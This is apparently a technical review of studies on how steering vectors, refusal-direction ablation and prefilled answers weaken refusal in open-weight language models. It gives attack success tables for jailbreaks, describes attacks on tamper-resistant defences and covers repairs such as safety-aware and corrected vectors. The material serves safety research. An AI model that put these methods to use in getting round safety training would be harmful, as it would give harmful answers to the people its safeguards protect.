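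The researchers chose each vector's strength to maximize answers to harmless requests that look suspicious and minimize answers to harmful ones. To test robustness, they added 25 jailbreak prompts shared online to the start of 100 harmful requests. The table gives safety scores, where 1 means no harmful answers, and the change after steering with two of the methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Difference-in-means | Partial orthogonalisation | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Difference-in-means | Partial orthogonalisation |
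|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.55 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 | +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

Difference-in-means steering raised the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered in one test set from 84% to 92%. The loss of safety was not statistically significant on plain harmful requests, but it was seven times as large under jailbreaks. A developer who tested without jailbreaks would probably release the steered model.

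Under jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain requests, the change ranged from a 10-point loss to a 5-point gain. General abilities mostly held up, although the directly optimised vector cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, by 29 points.

Llama-3.2-3B lost 8 to 15 points under jailbreaks, compared with 19 to 30 for the larger Llama, but it may be no more resistant to steering. Difference-in-means steering multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 3.4 in the smaller model and 3.3 in the larger one. The smaller model probably lost fewer points because it was much less likely to give harmful answers to begin with.

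Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods that most reduce false refusals often also reduce robustness the most. Their results support this only loosely. In Llama-3.1-8B, partial orthogonalisation raised the answer rate on a harder set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%. Difference-in-means raised it to only 58%, but reduced safety under jailbreaks slightly more.

A second experiment, on a task unrelated to refusal, had a similar result. The researchers steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Without any text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely changed, falling from 0.49 to 0.48 with difference-in-means steering. But the steered model was more easily misled by texts about a similar but different subject, such as a text about the 1996 basketball championship supplied with a question about the 1994 one. Accuracy on such questions fell from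 0.46 to 0.25. The weakness therefore seems to come from steering in general rather than from anything specific to refusals.

### Steering for compliance or JSON

Xiong and colleagues found that useful steering can fail even on plain harmful requests. They built a compliance vector from 100 ordinary questions, each paired with a cooperative answer and a refusal, and a JSON vector from 400 instructions, each written with and without a request for JSON. Neither set was meant to contain anything harmful.

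They then gave three models 400 HarmBench requests, first plainly and then through CoP (short for "composition of principles"), an automated attack that searches for a jailbreak prompt for each request. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Plain, unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector | CoP, unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 94.3 | 88.8 |
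| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 38.5 | 20.0 | 71.0 | 81.3 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.3 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 71.0 | 93.5 | 90.3 |

Steering alone raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the CoP jailbreak alone succeeded on more than 70% of requests in every model. For these models, the results are inconsistent with the claim that safety training resists single interventions.

Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, and the results for two of the three models support this. In Llama-2-7B, the compliance vector overcame 16% of the refusals of plain requests but 75% of the refusals that remained under CoP. In Gemma-7B, the shares were 23% and 78%. In Llama-3-8B, however, they were 37% and 35%, so steering overcame about the same share of refusals with the attack as without it.

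The effect of steering is easier to see with weaker attacks. In the small PAIR and TAP tests on Llama-2-7B described earlier, the compliance vector raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20%. The JSON vector added only two successes for PAIR and three for TAP out of 50 requests, and these increases could easily be due to chance.

### Why one study found so much more damage

On plain requests, steering to reduce refusals led to harmful answers 38.5% of the time in Xiong and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B, but only about 7% of the time in Goyal and Daumé's tests of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. How the researchers chose the steering strength probably explains much of the gap. Goyal and Daumé looked for a setting that preserved refusals of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues looked for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones, which favoured a vector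 that weakened justified refusals. They also steered several layers throughout the answer, whereas Goyal and Daumé edited one position in one layer.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. As they raised the steering strength in three equal steps, attack success on plain harmful requests rose to 0.4, 8 and then 24 points above the unsteered rate. A vector that passes a safety test at one strength can therefore fail at a somewhat higher one.

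The size of the measured safety loss also depends on the judge. Xiong and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, another public benchmark, and used two classifiers to detect refusals. Adding the compliance vector lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to the other.

With the JSON vector, refusals fell by only 2 or 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in harmful answers to HarmBench requests, from 2% to 20%. The harm from compliance steering is therefore better established for this model than the harm from JSON steering.

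### Evidence from the first tokens

To find out when steering takes effect, Xiong and colleagues used 125 harmful answers that another model had written to HarmBench requests. They gave these answers to both the original and the steered model, and compared the two models' predictions at each position. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_s P_t(s)\,\log\frac{P_t(s)}{Q_t(s)}$$

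Here $P_t(s)$ and $Q_t(s)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $s$ at position $t$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

For both vectors, it was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the shallow-alignment account. If steering makes a refusal less likely at the start, the model may go on to comply, much as it does after a prefill.

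The measurement shows how much the predictions changed but not in which direction. A JSON answer starts with different characters from an ordinary one, so the JSON vector would cause a large divergence at the start even if it had no effect on safety. Sample answers give some idea of the direction, since the original models opened with a refusal and the steered ones opened with a cheerful phrase or the start of a JSON object. But these few examples only illustrate the explanation and don't test it.

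### Reading a boundary off a picture

Xiong and colleagues also found that a linear probe on the activations could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy at every layer of the unsteered model. They then used t-SNE to plot the activations in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together, and drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side at layer 30, compared with 58.2% after JSON steering.

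These percentages are weak evidence. t-SNE does not preserve the distances between clusters, and another run can produce a different map. A line on the map may therefore not correspond to any boundary in the full activation space, let alone one that determines whether the model refuses. Xiong and colleagues describe the line as only illustrative. The percentages are also a poor guide to behaviour. Nearly the same share of requests crossed the line with either vector, but Llama-3-8B gave almost twice as many harmful answers with the compliance vector as with the JSON vector.

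The maps also compare steered harmful requests with unsteered harmless ones. But adding the same vector to both groups leaves them as far apart as before in the edited layer. The maps are therefore consistent with steering moving harmful requests past a fixed refusal threshold, but they do not support the paper's stronger claim that the two groups become inseparable. Applying the original probe to steered activations from both harmful and harmless requests would be a better test.

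Goyal and Daumé used a different kind of plot, based on principal component analysis (PCA), to explain why jailbreaks expose the damage. PCA projects activations onto the directions in which they vary most. This projection is linear, so a straight line in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary in the full space, although the plot leaves out all the other directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. As in the threshold model, a push towards compliance could therefore move the prefixed requests across the refusal boundary while leaving plain harmful requests on the refusing side.

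### Building safety into the vector

A simple remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. Goyal and Daumé's results above already include this precaution. For difference-in-means steering of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss under jailbreaks was 28 points with or without it. For the directly optimised vector, the precaution reduced the loss from 32 points to 19, but the steered model then refused more of the harder harmless requests than the unsteered model did.

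Partial orthogonalisation builds in safety by adjusting a vector before ablating it from the model's activations. It starts with the difference vector between suspicious-looking harmless requests and ordinary ones, then subtracts part of that vector's component along the difference vector between harmful requests and ordinary ones.

In the imaginary model with a two-number residual stream, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the difference vector for false refusals is (2, 1). Its component along the refusal direction is 2, and subtracting that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Ablating that vector from the activation for picking a stranger's lock changes (5, 5) to (4.2, 5.6). The component along the refusal direction is still 7, so the model should still refuse.

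This worked well for plain requests in all four real models, with changes between −3 and +5 points. Under jailbreaks, it cut the loss from 15 points to 9 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 28 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible reason for the remaining loss is that disguised harmful requests resemble harmless requests that look suspicious. If so, a model that has stopped refusing suspicious-looking harmless requests will also answer some disguised harmful ones.

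Xiong and colleagues had more success with a safety-aware steering vector, which they call STEER-BIND. They built it from 50 harmless instructions paired with cooperative answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the results in per cent were:

| Steering | Plain harmful requests answered | CoP success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 73 | 2 |
| Compliance vector | 36 | 93 | 0 |
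| Safety-aware vector | 5 | 76 | 1 |

The safety-aware vector removed nearly all of the damage. But the unsteered model refused only 2% of these harmless requests, so there was little for any vector to improve. A vector that did almost nothing would have produced similar figures. To show that the new vector is both safe and useful, the researchers would need to test it on harmless requests that the model often refuses, like those Goyal and Daumé used. The result for the compliance vector under CoP is 12 points higher than in the test with 400 requests, which suggests that these figures are fairly noisy. Xiong and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

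### Repairing a vector afterwards

Li and Kasneci start with a finished steering vector and remove only the part that weakens safety. They search for a direction and subtract the vector's component along it, applying the ablation formula to the vector instead of the activations.

The search looks for a new vector that restores the probability of typical refusal words in answers to harmful requests. The new vector must also change behaviour in nearly the same way as the old one, without making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The harmful requests used in the search were either plain or placed in one of three fixed jailbreak templates.

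The researchers tested the repaired vectors on those four conditions and on three attacks that the search had not used: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts. The average attack success rates across all seven conditions and the three traits, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
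| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 |

The original vectors had the same weakness that Goyal and Daumé found, although they were not intended to reduce refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B, they raised attack success by 1.4 points on plain requests but by 37 points with AutoDAN. The repaired vectors reduced the AutoDAN increase to 2.5 points. Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the vectors helped much less than removing the learned one (the section "Why some steering vectors weaken refusal" discusses this overlap).

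Reversing a vector does not reliably make it safe. Steering away from a trait mostly lowered attack success in the two Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction often raised it.

The repair had only minor drawbacks. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On XSTest's harmless requests that look suspicious, false refusals rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Both constraints were necessary. Without them, in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed, because the model refused most questions.

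Goyal and Daumé warned that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks might not protect against new ones. The results with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN are encouraging on that point. However, these attacks were all published by 2024, and the repair has to be learned for each vector. A repaired vector also leaves the model's original weaknesses largely in place, as the 15.7% for Qwen2.5-7B shows.

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch, which means repeating adversarial tests on the steered model whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change. The tests above suggest that retesting is worth the effort even for a vector that has already passed a test on harmful requests without jailbreak prompts.

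### Larger and newer models

The main models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to models current in late 2026.

The newest model that Xiong and colleagues tested was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025. On 50 requests, the compliance vector raised attack success from 0% to 6% (3 more requests) without a jailbreak and from 62% to 84% (11 more) with the CoP jailbreak. In a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks, attack success rose from 0% to 2% without CoP and from 52% to 70% with it. Testing either model only on plain requests would have missed most of the increase.

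The ICML 2026 version of the paper extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning. It is also more cautious. Xiong and colleagues changed their claim that benign steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to say that it "can erode" it.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports a more reassuring result on a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which tends to refuse politically sensitive questions about China or answer them with the government's position. Steering removed this behaviour while the model remained safe on JailbreakBench. To limit side effects, the researchers chose settings that changed the model's ordinary answers as little as possible. However, JailbreakBench is a set of plain harmful requests, so the result is evidence of control specificity. Goyal and Daumé's steered models also mostly passed that kind of test, but failed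 once jailbreaks were added.

Greater size doesn't seem to protect a model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that under jailbreak templates, steering changed attack success more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, even though the larger ones started with lower attack success. In Li and Kasneci's two Qwen models, attack success also rose more at 14 billion parameters (18 points on average) than at 7 billion (about 11). There appear to be no published tests that combine useful steering with jailbreaks on the open-weight models of 2026, such as the Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 models from which Young removed refusals.

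## Why some steering vectors weaken refusal

Adding a steering vector can make a model easier to jailbreak even when the vector's purpose, such as producing JSON or encouraging corrigibility, has no obvious connection with refusal. The leading explanation is that the vector may point partly against the refusal direction, so adding it also lowers the refusal signal.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between a steering vector $v$ and the refusal direction $r$, which has a length of 1:

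$$\cos\theta = \frac{r \cdot v}{|v|}$$

In the threshold model, the imaginary JSON vector was (−2, −1) and the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −2 and the JSON vector's length is 2.24, so the cosine is −0.89, and the JSON vector points almost directly opposite to the refusal direction.

A real steering vector has thousands of dimensions, and one built for another purpose would rarely overlap with $r$ so strongly. But even a slight overlap can weaken refusal. Adding $\alpha v$ moves an activation along $r$ by $\alpha\,|v|\cos\theta$, so a vector with a length of 20 and a cosine of only −0.1 changes the refusal signal as much as the imaginary vector does.

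If this explanation is right, vectors with a negative cosine should lead to more harmful answers, vectors with a positive cosine should lead to more refusals, and reversing a vector should reverse its effect.

### Nine traits in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested these predictions on four Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and on a Llama and a Gemma with 7 billion each. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), survival instinct, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added and subtracted each vector at several strengths.

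The researchers sent the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first plainly and then in two templates from *Jailbroken*, one demanding an agreeable opening and the other forbidding refusal wording. The attack success rate excludes answers that the judge marked as incomprehensible. These made up less than 5% of the answers in nearly every test, so broken text had little influence on the results.

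Steering changed attack success much more with a template than on plain requests. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. In one example, Qwen 14B refused to explain how to counterfeit money when the researchers added only the sycophancy vector, and again when they used only the template that requires an opening. When they used both, it gave instructions. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, but it fits the claim about stacked interventions.

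Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects. To test the link with overlap, the researchers first calculated how quickly attack success rose or fell as they strengthened each vector. They then fitted a straight line relating this slope to the vector's cosine with the refusal direction:

$$\text{slope} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos\theta$$

A negative $\gamma_1$ means that vectors pointing against refusal raise attack success faster. The fit's $R^2$ is the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine accounts for. With the template that demands an opening, $R^2$ was at least 0.85 in five of the models but only 0.02 in Qwen 3B. Steering changed Qwen 3B's results with this template by an average of 1.4 points, so there was little variation to explain. Qwen 3B's $R^2$ was 0.88 with the template that forbids refusal wording. Across all six models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.64 to 0.98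 with that template and from 0.61 to 0.92 on plain requests.

The fitted lines also suggest why a jailbreak makes steering more dangerous. In Qwen 14B, when the cosine was 0.1 lower, attack success rose about 2 points more per unit of steering strength on plain requests, but about 15 points more with the template that forbids refusal wording. The threshold model predicts this kind of difference.

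The same overlap predicted false refusals in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, reduced false refusals as its strength increased. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased them. A drop in false refusals may therefore come from the same change that helps jailbreaks succeed.

Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, so the exact $R^2$ values are uncertain. The researchers also checked whether steering had damaged the models' general abilities, which could also explain the extra harmful answers. Most scores barely changed, but the check is uninformative for Gemma 7B because it scored 22% on MMLU even without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

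### Removing the overlapping part

A strong correlation doesn't prove that the overlap causes the harm. To test this, Li, Fastowski and colleagues applied the ablation formula to each steering vector before adding it to the model. This removed the vector's overlap with the refusal direction but left the model's own refusal signal in place. If the overlap were the whole cause, the edited vectors should have almost no effect on safety.

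The table shows the average size of the change in attack success, in percentage points, before and after this correction. The average covers all traits and strengths and treats rises and falls alike.

| Model | Plain requests | Opening demanded | Refusal wording forbidden | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 20% |
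| Qwen 14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 | 19% |
| Llama 7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 15% |

The effect shrank in all 18 comparisons, which is good evidence that the overlap causes some of the harm. But in the five larger models, the correction removed only about 15% to 25% of the effect.

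### Why most of the effect remains

It may seem odd that the cosine predicts the harm so well when removing the overlap prevents so little of it. Both can be true if vectors that point against $r$ also tend to point against other directions involved in refusal. Suppose refusal depends equally on $r$ and on a perpendicular direction $s$. Here are three imaginary steering vectors:

| Vector | Part along $r$ | Part along $s$ | Change in refusal signal | Change after removing the $r$ part |
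|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| B | −2 | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The part along $r$ predicts each vector's effect perfectly, but removing it reduces the effect by only a fifth.

Independent evidence for additional directions includes the refusal cones described earlier. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) adds evidence from Gemma 2 9B, where two sets of internal features produced different kinds of refusal. Strengthening one set made the model respond to ordinary prompts with safety warnings, while strengthening the other made it deflect them. The effects of ablating each set at different layers suggested two separate circuits rather than two detectors feeding one mechanism. The separation was clearest at layer 20, while at layer 31, removing the first set also affected refusals outside its category.

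Li, Fastowski and colleagues also suggest that later layers may turn the cleaned vector back into a push against refusal. This would resemble the mutual influence that Wollschläger and colleagues found between perpendicular refusal directions. Researchers could test the suggestion by adding a cleaned vector and tracking the refusal signal through the later layers.

Part of the gap may also come from how the study measured the effect. Attack success counts only the requests that cross the refusal threshold, so it doesn't fall in proportion to the steering effect. In the earlier example with ten harmful requests, the jailbreak prompt alone got one answered. Adding a steering vector that lowered every score by 4 would get all ten answered. If a correction reduced that drop to 2, the model would still answer eight. The correction would have removed half of the vector's effect on the scores but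 only two of the nine extra harmful answers, or 22%. The study averaged over weak and strong steering, which should reduce this distortion but probably not eliminate it.

The averages also count rises and falls alike, so small random changes don't cancel out. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so one changed answer moves the result by a point. On plain requests, where the average changes were 1.5 to 4.2 points, some of the change left after the correction may be noise. Such noise can't explain the 17.4 points left in Qwen 14B.

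*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that tampering with shared steering data can produce a vector that still does its advertised job but also weakens refusal. Removing the refusal direction $r$ from these vectors eliminated about 82% of the added attack success, because the tampering had turned them towards $r$. The correction therefore works well when most of the harm lies along $r$, and later layers evidently do not always rebuild what it removes. This makes additional directions a more likely explanation than rebuilding for the vectors that Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested, although the two studies used different models and traits.

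Other results are hard to explain by overlap with any single direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors led to some harmful answers, even though such vectors have almost no overlap with the refusal direction on average. This is weak evidence against the overlap explanation, because a very long vector can have a noticeable effect even if its cosine with the refusal direction is tiny. Llama-3.1-8B provides stronger evidence, because steering it in either direction often raised attack success, even though reversing a vector reverses the sign of its overlap.

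The effect can also depend on the attack. Li and Kasneci tested a vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B's answers shorter. It raised attack success by 8 points on average over seven conditions and by 26 points with AutoDAN, but lowered it by 21 points with GCG. Because the same vector had opposite effects, a single cosine similarity can't predict both. GCG's gibberish suffixes may be more sensitive than readable prompts to any change in the model's activations.

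### Learning which part to remove

The search in Li and Kasneci's repair, described in the previous section, starts with a random direction and doesn't assume that the harm lies along the known refusal direction. It minimizes three scores, called losses, one for each of its aims. The safety and false-refusal losses compare the probabilities of typical refusal tokens with those in the unsteered model, over the first four tokens of the answer. The effect loss compares predictions under the repaired vector with those under the original vector, over the first 16 tokens.

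The search minimises the safety loss and gives either of the other two losses more weight whenever it exceeds a set limit. It reduces the weight again once the loss is back within the limit. This avoids having to decide in advance how much each loss matters, as a simple sum of the three would require. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, false refusals began above the limit, and the search corrected this over roughly the first 150 steps.

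The table compares this repair with removing the refusal direction. The worst case is the highest attack success rate across all combinations of trait and attack. All figures are percentages.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-14B, mean | Qwen2.5-14B, worst | Qwen2.5-7B, worst | Llama-3.1-8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 20.6 | 43.5 | 4.7 |
| Original | 26.8 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.8 | 35.9 | 61.4 | 51.4 |
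| Learned direction removed | 7.5 | 20.3 | 29.5 | 8.3 |

Removing the refusal direction eliminated 45% of the average increase in Qwen2.5-14B, more than in the earlier study, which used different traits and attacks. In the other two models, it eliminated only about 15% and left the worst case almost unchanged. A developer who relied on this correction alone could still release a version of Llama-3.1-8B that answers half of the harmful requests under the most effective attack.

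The learned correction also worked against the three attacks not used in the search. The next table gives the change in attack success relative to the unsteered model, in percentage points, for the original vector and then the repaired one. The figures are averages over three traits at the highest steering strength tested.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.2 → −16.0 | +19.6 → −18.5 | +10.1 → +0.3 |
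| Qwen2.5-14B | +21.2 → −0.3 | +47.7 → +1.4 | +12.1 → +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +24.7 → +4.4 | +29.9 → +1.7 | +16.4 → +3.2 |

Some results were weaker than the average across traits. At the same strength, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success by 12.5 points with the template that demands an opening, and by 7 points on plain requests. The original vector had raised both by more than 40 points, so the repair removed most of the increase.

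Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a steering vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Their results support this, since the repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect. But some of the improvement in safety comes from an added push towards refusal. Removing only the harmful part should return attack success to the unsteered rate, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B it fell well below that. The safety loss can keep falling after refusal is back to normal, so the search tends to select vectors that make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it would without steering.

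### One direction for each vector

Removing one learned direction works well even if refusal depends on several, because any one steering vector overlaps with all of those directions in a fixed proportion. In the imaginary example, vector A has −1 along $r$ and −4 along $s$. Both parts lie along the single direction (1, 4), so removing that direction removes both. This holds for any number of refusal directions.

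Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four and eight learned directions from Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector. Attack success was 6.8 points below the unsteered rate with one direction removed, 8.7 points below with two, 6.8 with four and 6.0 with eight. They consider this consistent with earlier evidence that extra refusal dimensions add little. However, removing any set of directions from a single vector gives exactly the same result as removing one suitably chosen direction. The differences must therefore come from how well each search for directions went, and the experiment can't show how many directions refusal depends on.

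The repair's success also does not show whether additional directions or later layers explain why removing the refusal direction has so little effect. The search scores each vector by the model's output, which includes the effects of both.

The best direction to remove depends on the steering vector. Li and Kasneci compared the directions they had learned for different traits in the same model and found cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so the directions were related but far from identical. They then averaged the three directions learned for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the result from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This reduced the average rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

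A shared correction could therefore give a developer some quick protection, but a separate repair for each vector works better. Each repair takes 90 to 120 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, which is not long for a vector that many people will use.

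## Refusal removal combined with a prefilled answer

Someone who has downloaded a model can ablate its refusal direction and also write the first words of its answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a short, agreeable prefill cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. In a base model with no safety training, blocking the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly because language models continue whatever text they are given, whereas ablation acts on refusal itself.

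A model that withstands one of these interventions might still fail when both are applied. Kuo and colleagues tested this on ordinary chat models and on models with two defences designed for open weights.

### Two defences against fine-tuning

Both defences are forms of tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep safety behaviour in place after someone modifies the model. They were designed mainly to resist fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can undo ordinary refusal training in a few steps.

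Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates such attacks during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how strongly the attacked copy still prefers refusals, and adjusts the original so that later copies hold up better. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises the average over attacks of

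$$\lambda_1\,L_{\text{refusal}}\big(A(\theta)\big) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the attacked copy prefers refusals, and the second is low when the original keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two losses. TAR protected refusals only modestly. After fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 64% of jailbreak prompts with TAR and 73% without it.

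*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, a training method that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning lowers a loss by moving the weights against its gradient. SEAM minimises $\cos(g_a, g_b)$, where $g_a$ is the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. This pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at harmless tasks. Two further losses make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely. In Llama-2 7B trained with SEAM, the strongest fine-tuning attack lowered the average score on four ability tests from about 51% to below 30%.

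Ablation involves no fine-tuning, so it doesn't trigger this collapse. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model scored 63.0% on MMLU before ablation and 61.5% after.

### Gains, ceilings and losses

Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained SEAM on different data than Wang and colleagues used, and their TAR training simulated shorter attacks than the original training did. The results may therefore not apply exactly to the defences as first published.

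The prefill was one generic phrase of agreement, the same for every request. For ablation, the researchers tried 48 to 96 versions of the edit, depending on the model's size, and counted a request as broken if any version produced a harmful answer. The paper dates from May 2026. Its latest revision, from October 2026, gives these attack success rates, in per cent, on BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm:

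| Model | Neither | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no added defence | 15 | 30 | 68 | 80 |
| 3B, no added defence | 16 | 37 | 59 | 89 |
| 8B, no added defence | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| 1B with SEAM | 5 | 14 | 38 | 61 |
| 3B with SEAM | 3 | 20 | 41 | 80 |
| 8B with SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| 1B with TAR | 4 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 3B with TAR | 6 | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| 8B with TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

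The researchers tested the 8B models on two more benchmarks:

| Benchmark and defence | Neither | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, none | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench, none | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

The 3B SEAM model (the first example in the section on compounding) best fits the claim about stacked interventions, rising from 20% and 41% with each intervention alone to 80% with both. A small Qwen model with SEAM showed a similar pattern on BeaverTails, with 34% for the prefill alone, 16% for ablation alone and 63% for both. At least 13% of the requests to that model therefore needed both interventions.

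In the 8B model without an added defence, ablation already worked so well that the prefill added at most 2 points. The 8B SEAM model's rate on BeaverTails had more room to rise, but it stayed at 73% when the prefill was added. This may be partly because the prefill was weak, since it added only 4 points when used alone. A more effective prefill from Struppek and colleagues' study might have produced a larger gain.

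The gains occurred in the smaller models, but size may not be the cause. The 8B model comes from the Llama 3.1 release and the smaller ones from Llama 3.2, so their training also differed.

Adding the prefill sometimes made the attack less successful. On AdvBench, the rate fell from 96% to 88% for the 8B model with SEAM and from 62% to 43% for the 8B model with TAR. The three prediction rules described earlier would give 66% to 85% for TAR. When the small Qwen and Gemma models are included, the rate fell in 8 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Falls of a few points could be due to chance, but the 19-point fall with TAR probably isn't.

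Such losses don't protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can simply leave out the prefill.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

The ablation figures for the 8B models allow 96 attempts at each request. Kuo and colleagues also measured smaller budgets. They chose versions of the edit either at random or by their success on a separate validation set. The results for the 8B models, in per cent, were:

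| Benchmark and defence | One random version | 20 random versions | Best version on validation set | All 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 4 | 39 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 19 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 4 | 49 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 13 | 52 | 30 | 68 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 5 | 56 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 30 | 66 | 40 | 77 |

For SEAM on AdvBench, the success rate was 4% with one random version of the edit and 96% with all 96 versions. The 4% is low because most versions do very little. The version that did best on the validation set succeeded on 84% of the test requests alone. Since the average is 4%, at most about five versions can be that effective. An attacker has to search for a good version but can then reuse it on new requests, so the 96% does not come mainly from repeated attempts.

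Validation results did not always predict test results. On HarmBench, the version that did best against SEAM in validation succeeded on only 8% of the test requests, although the best five together succeeded on 90%.

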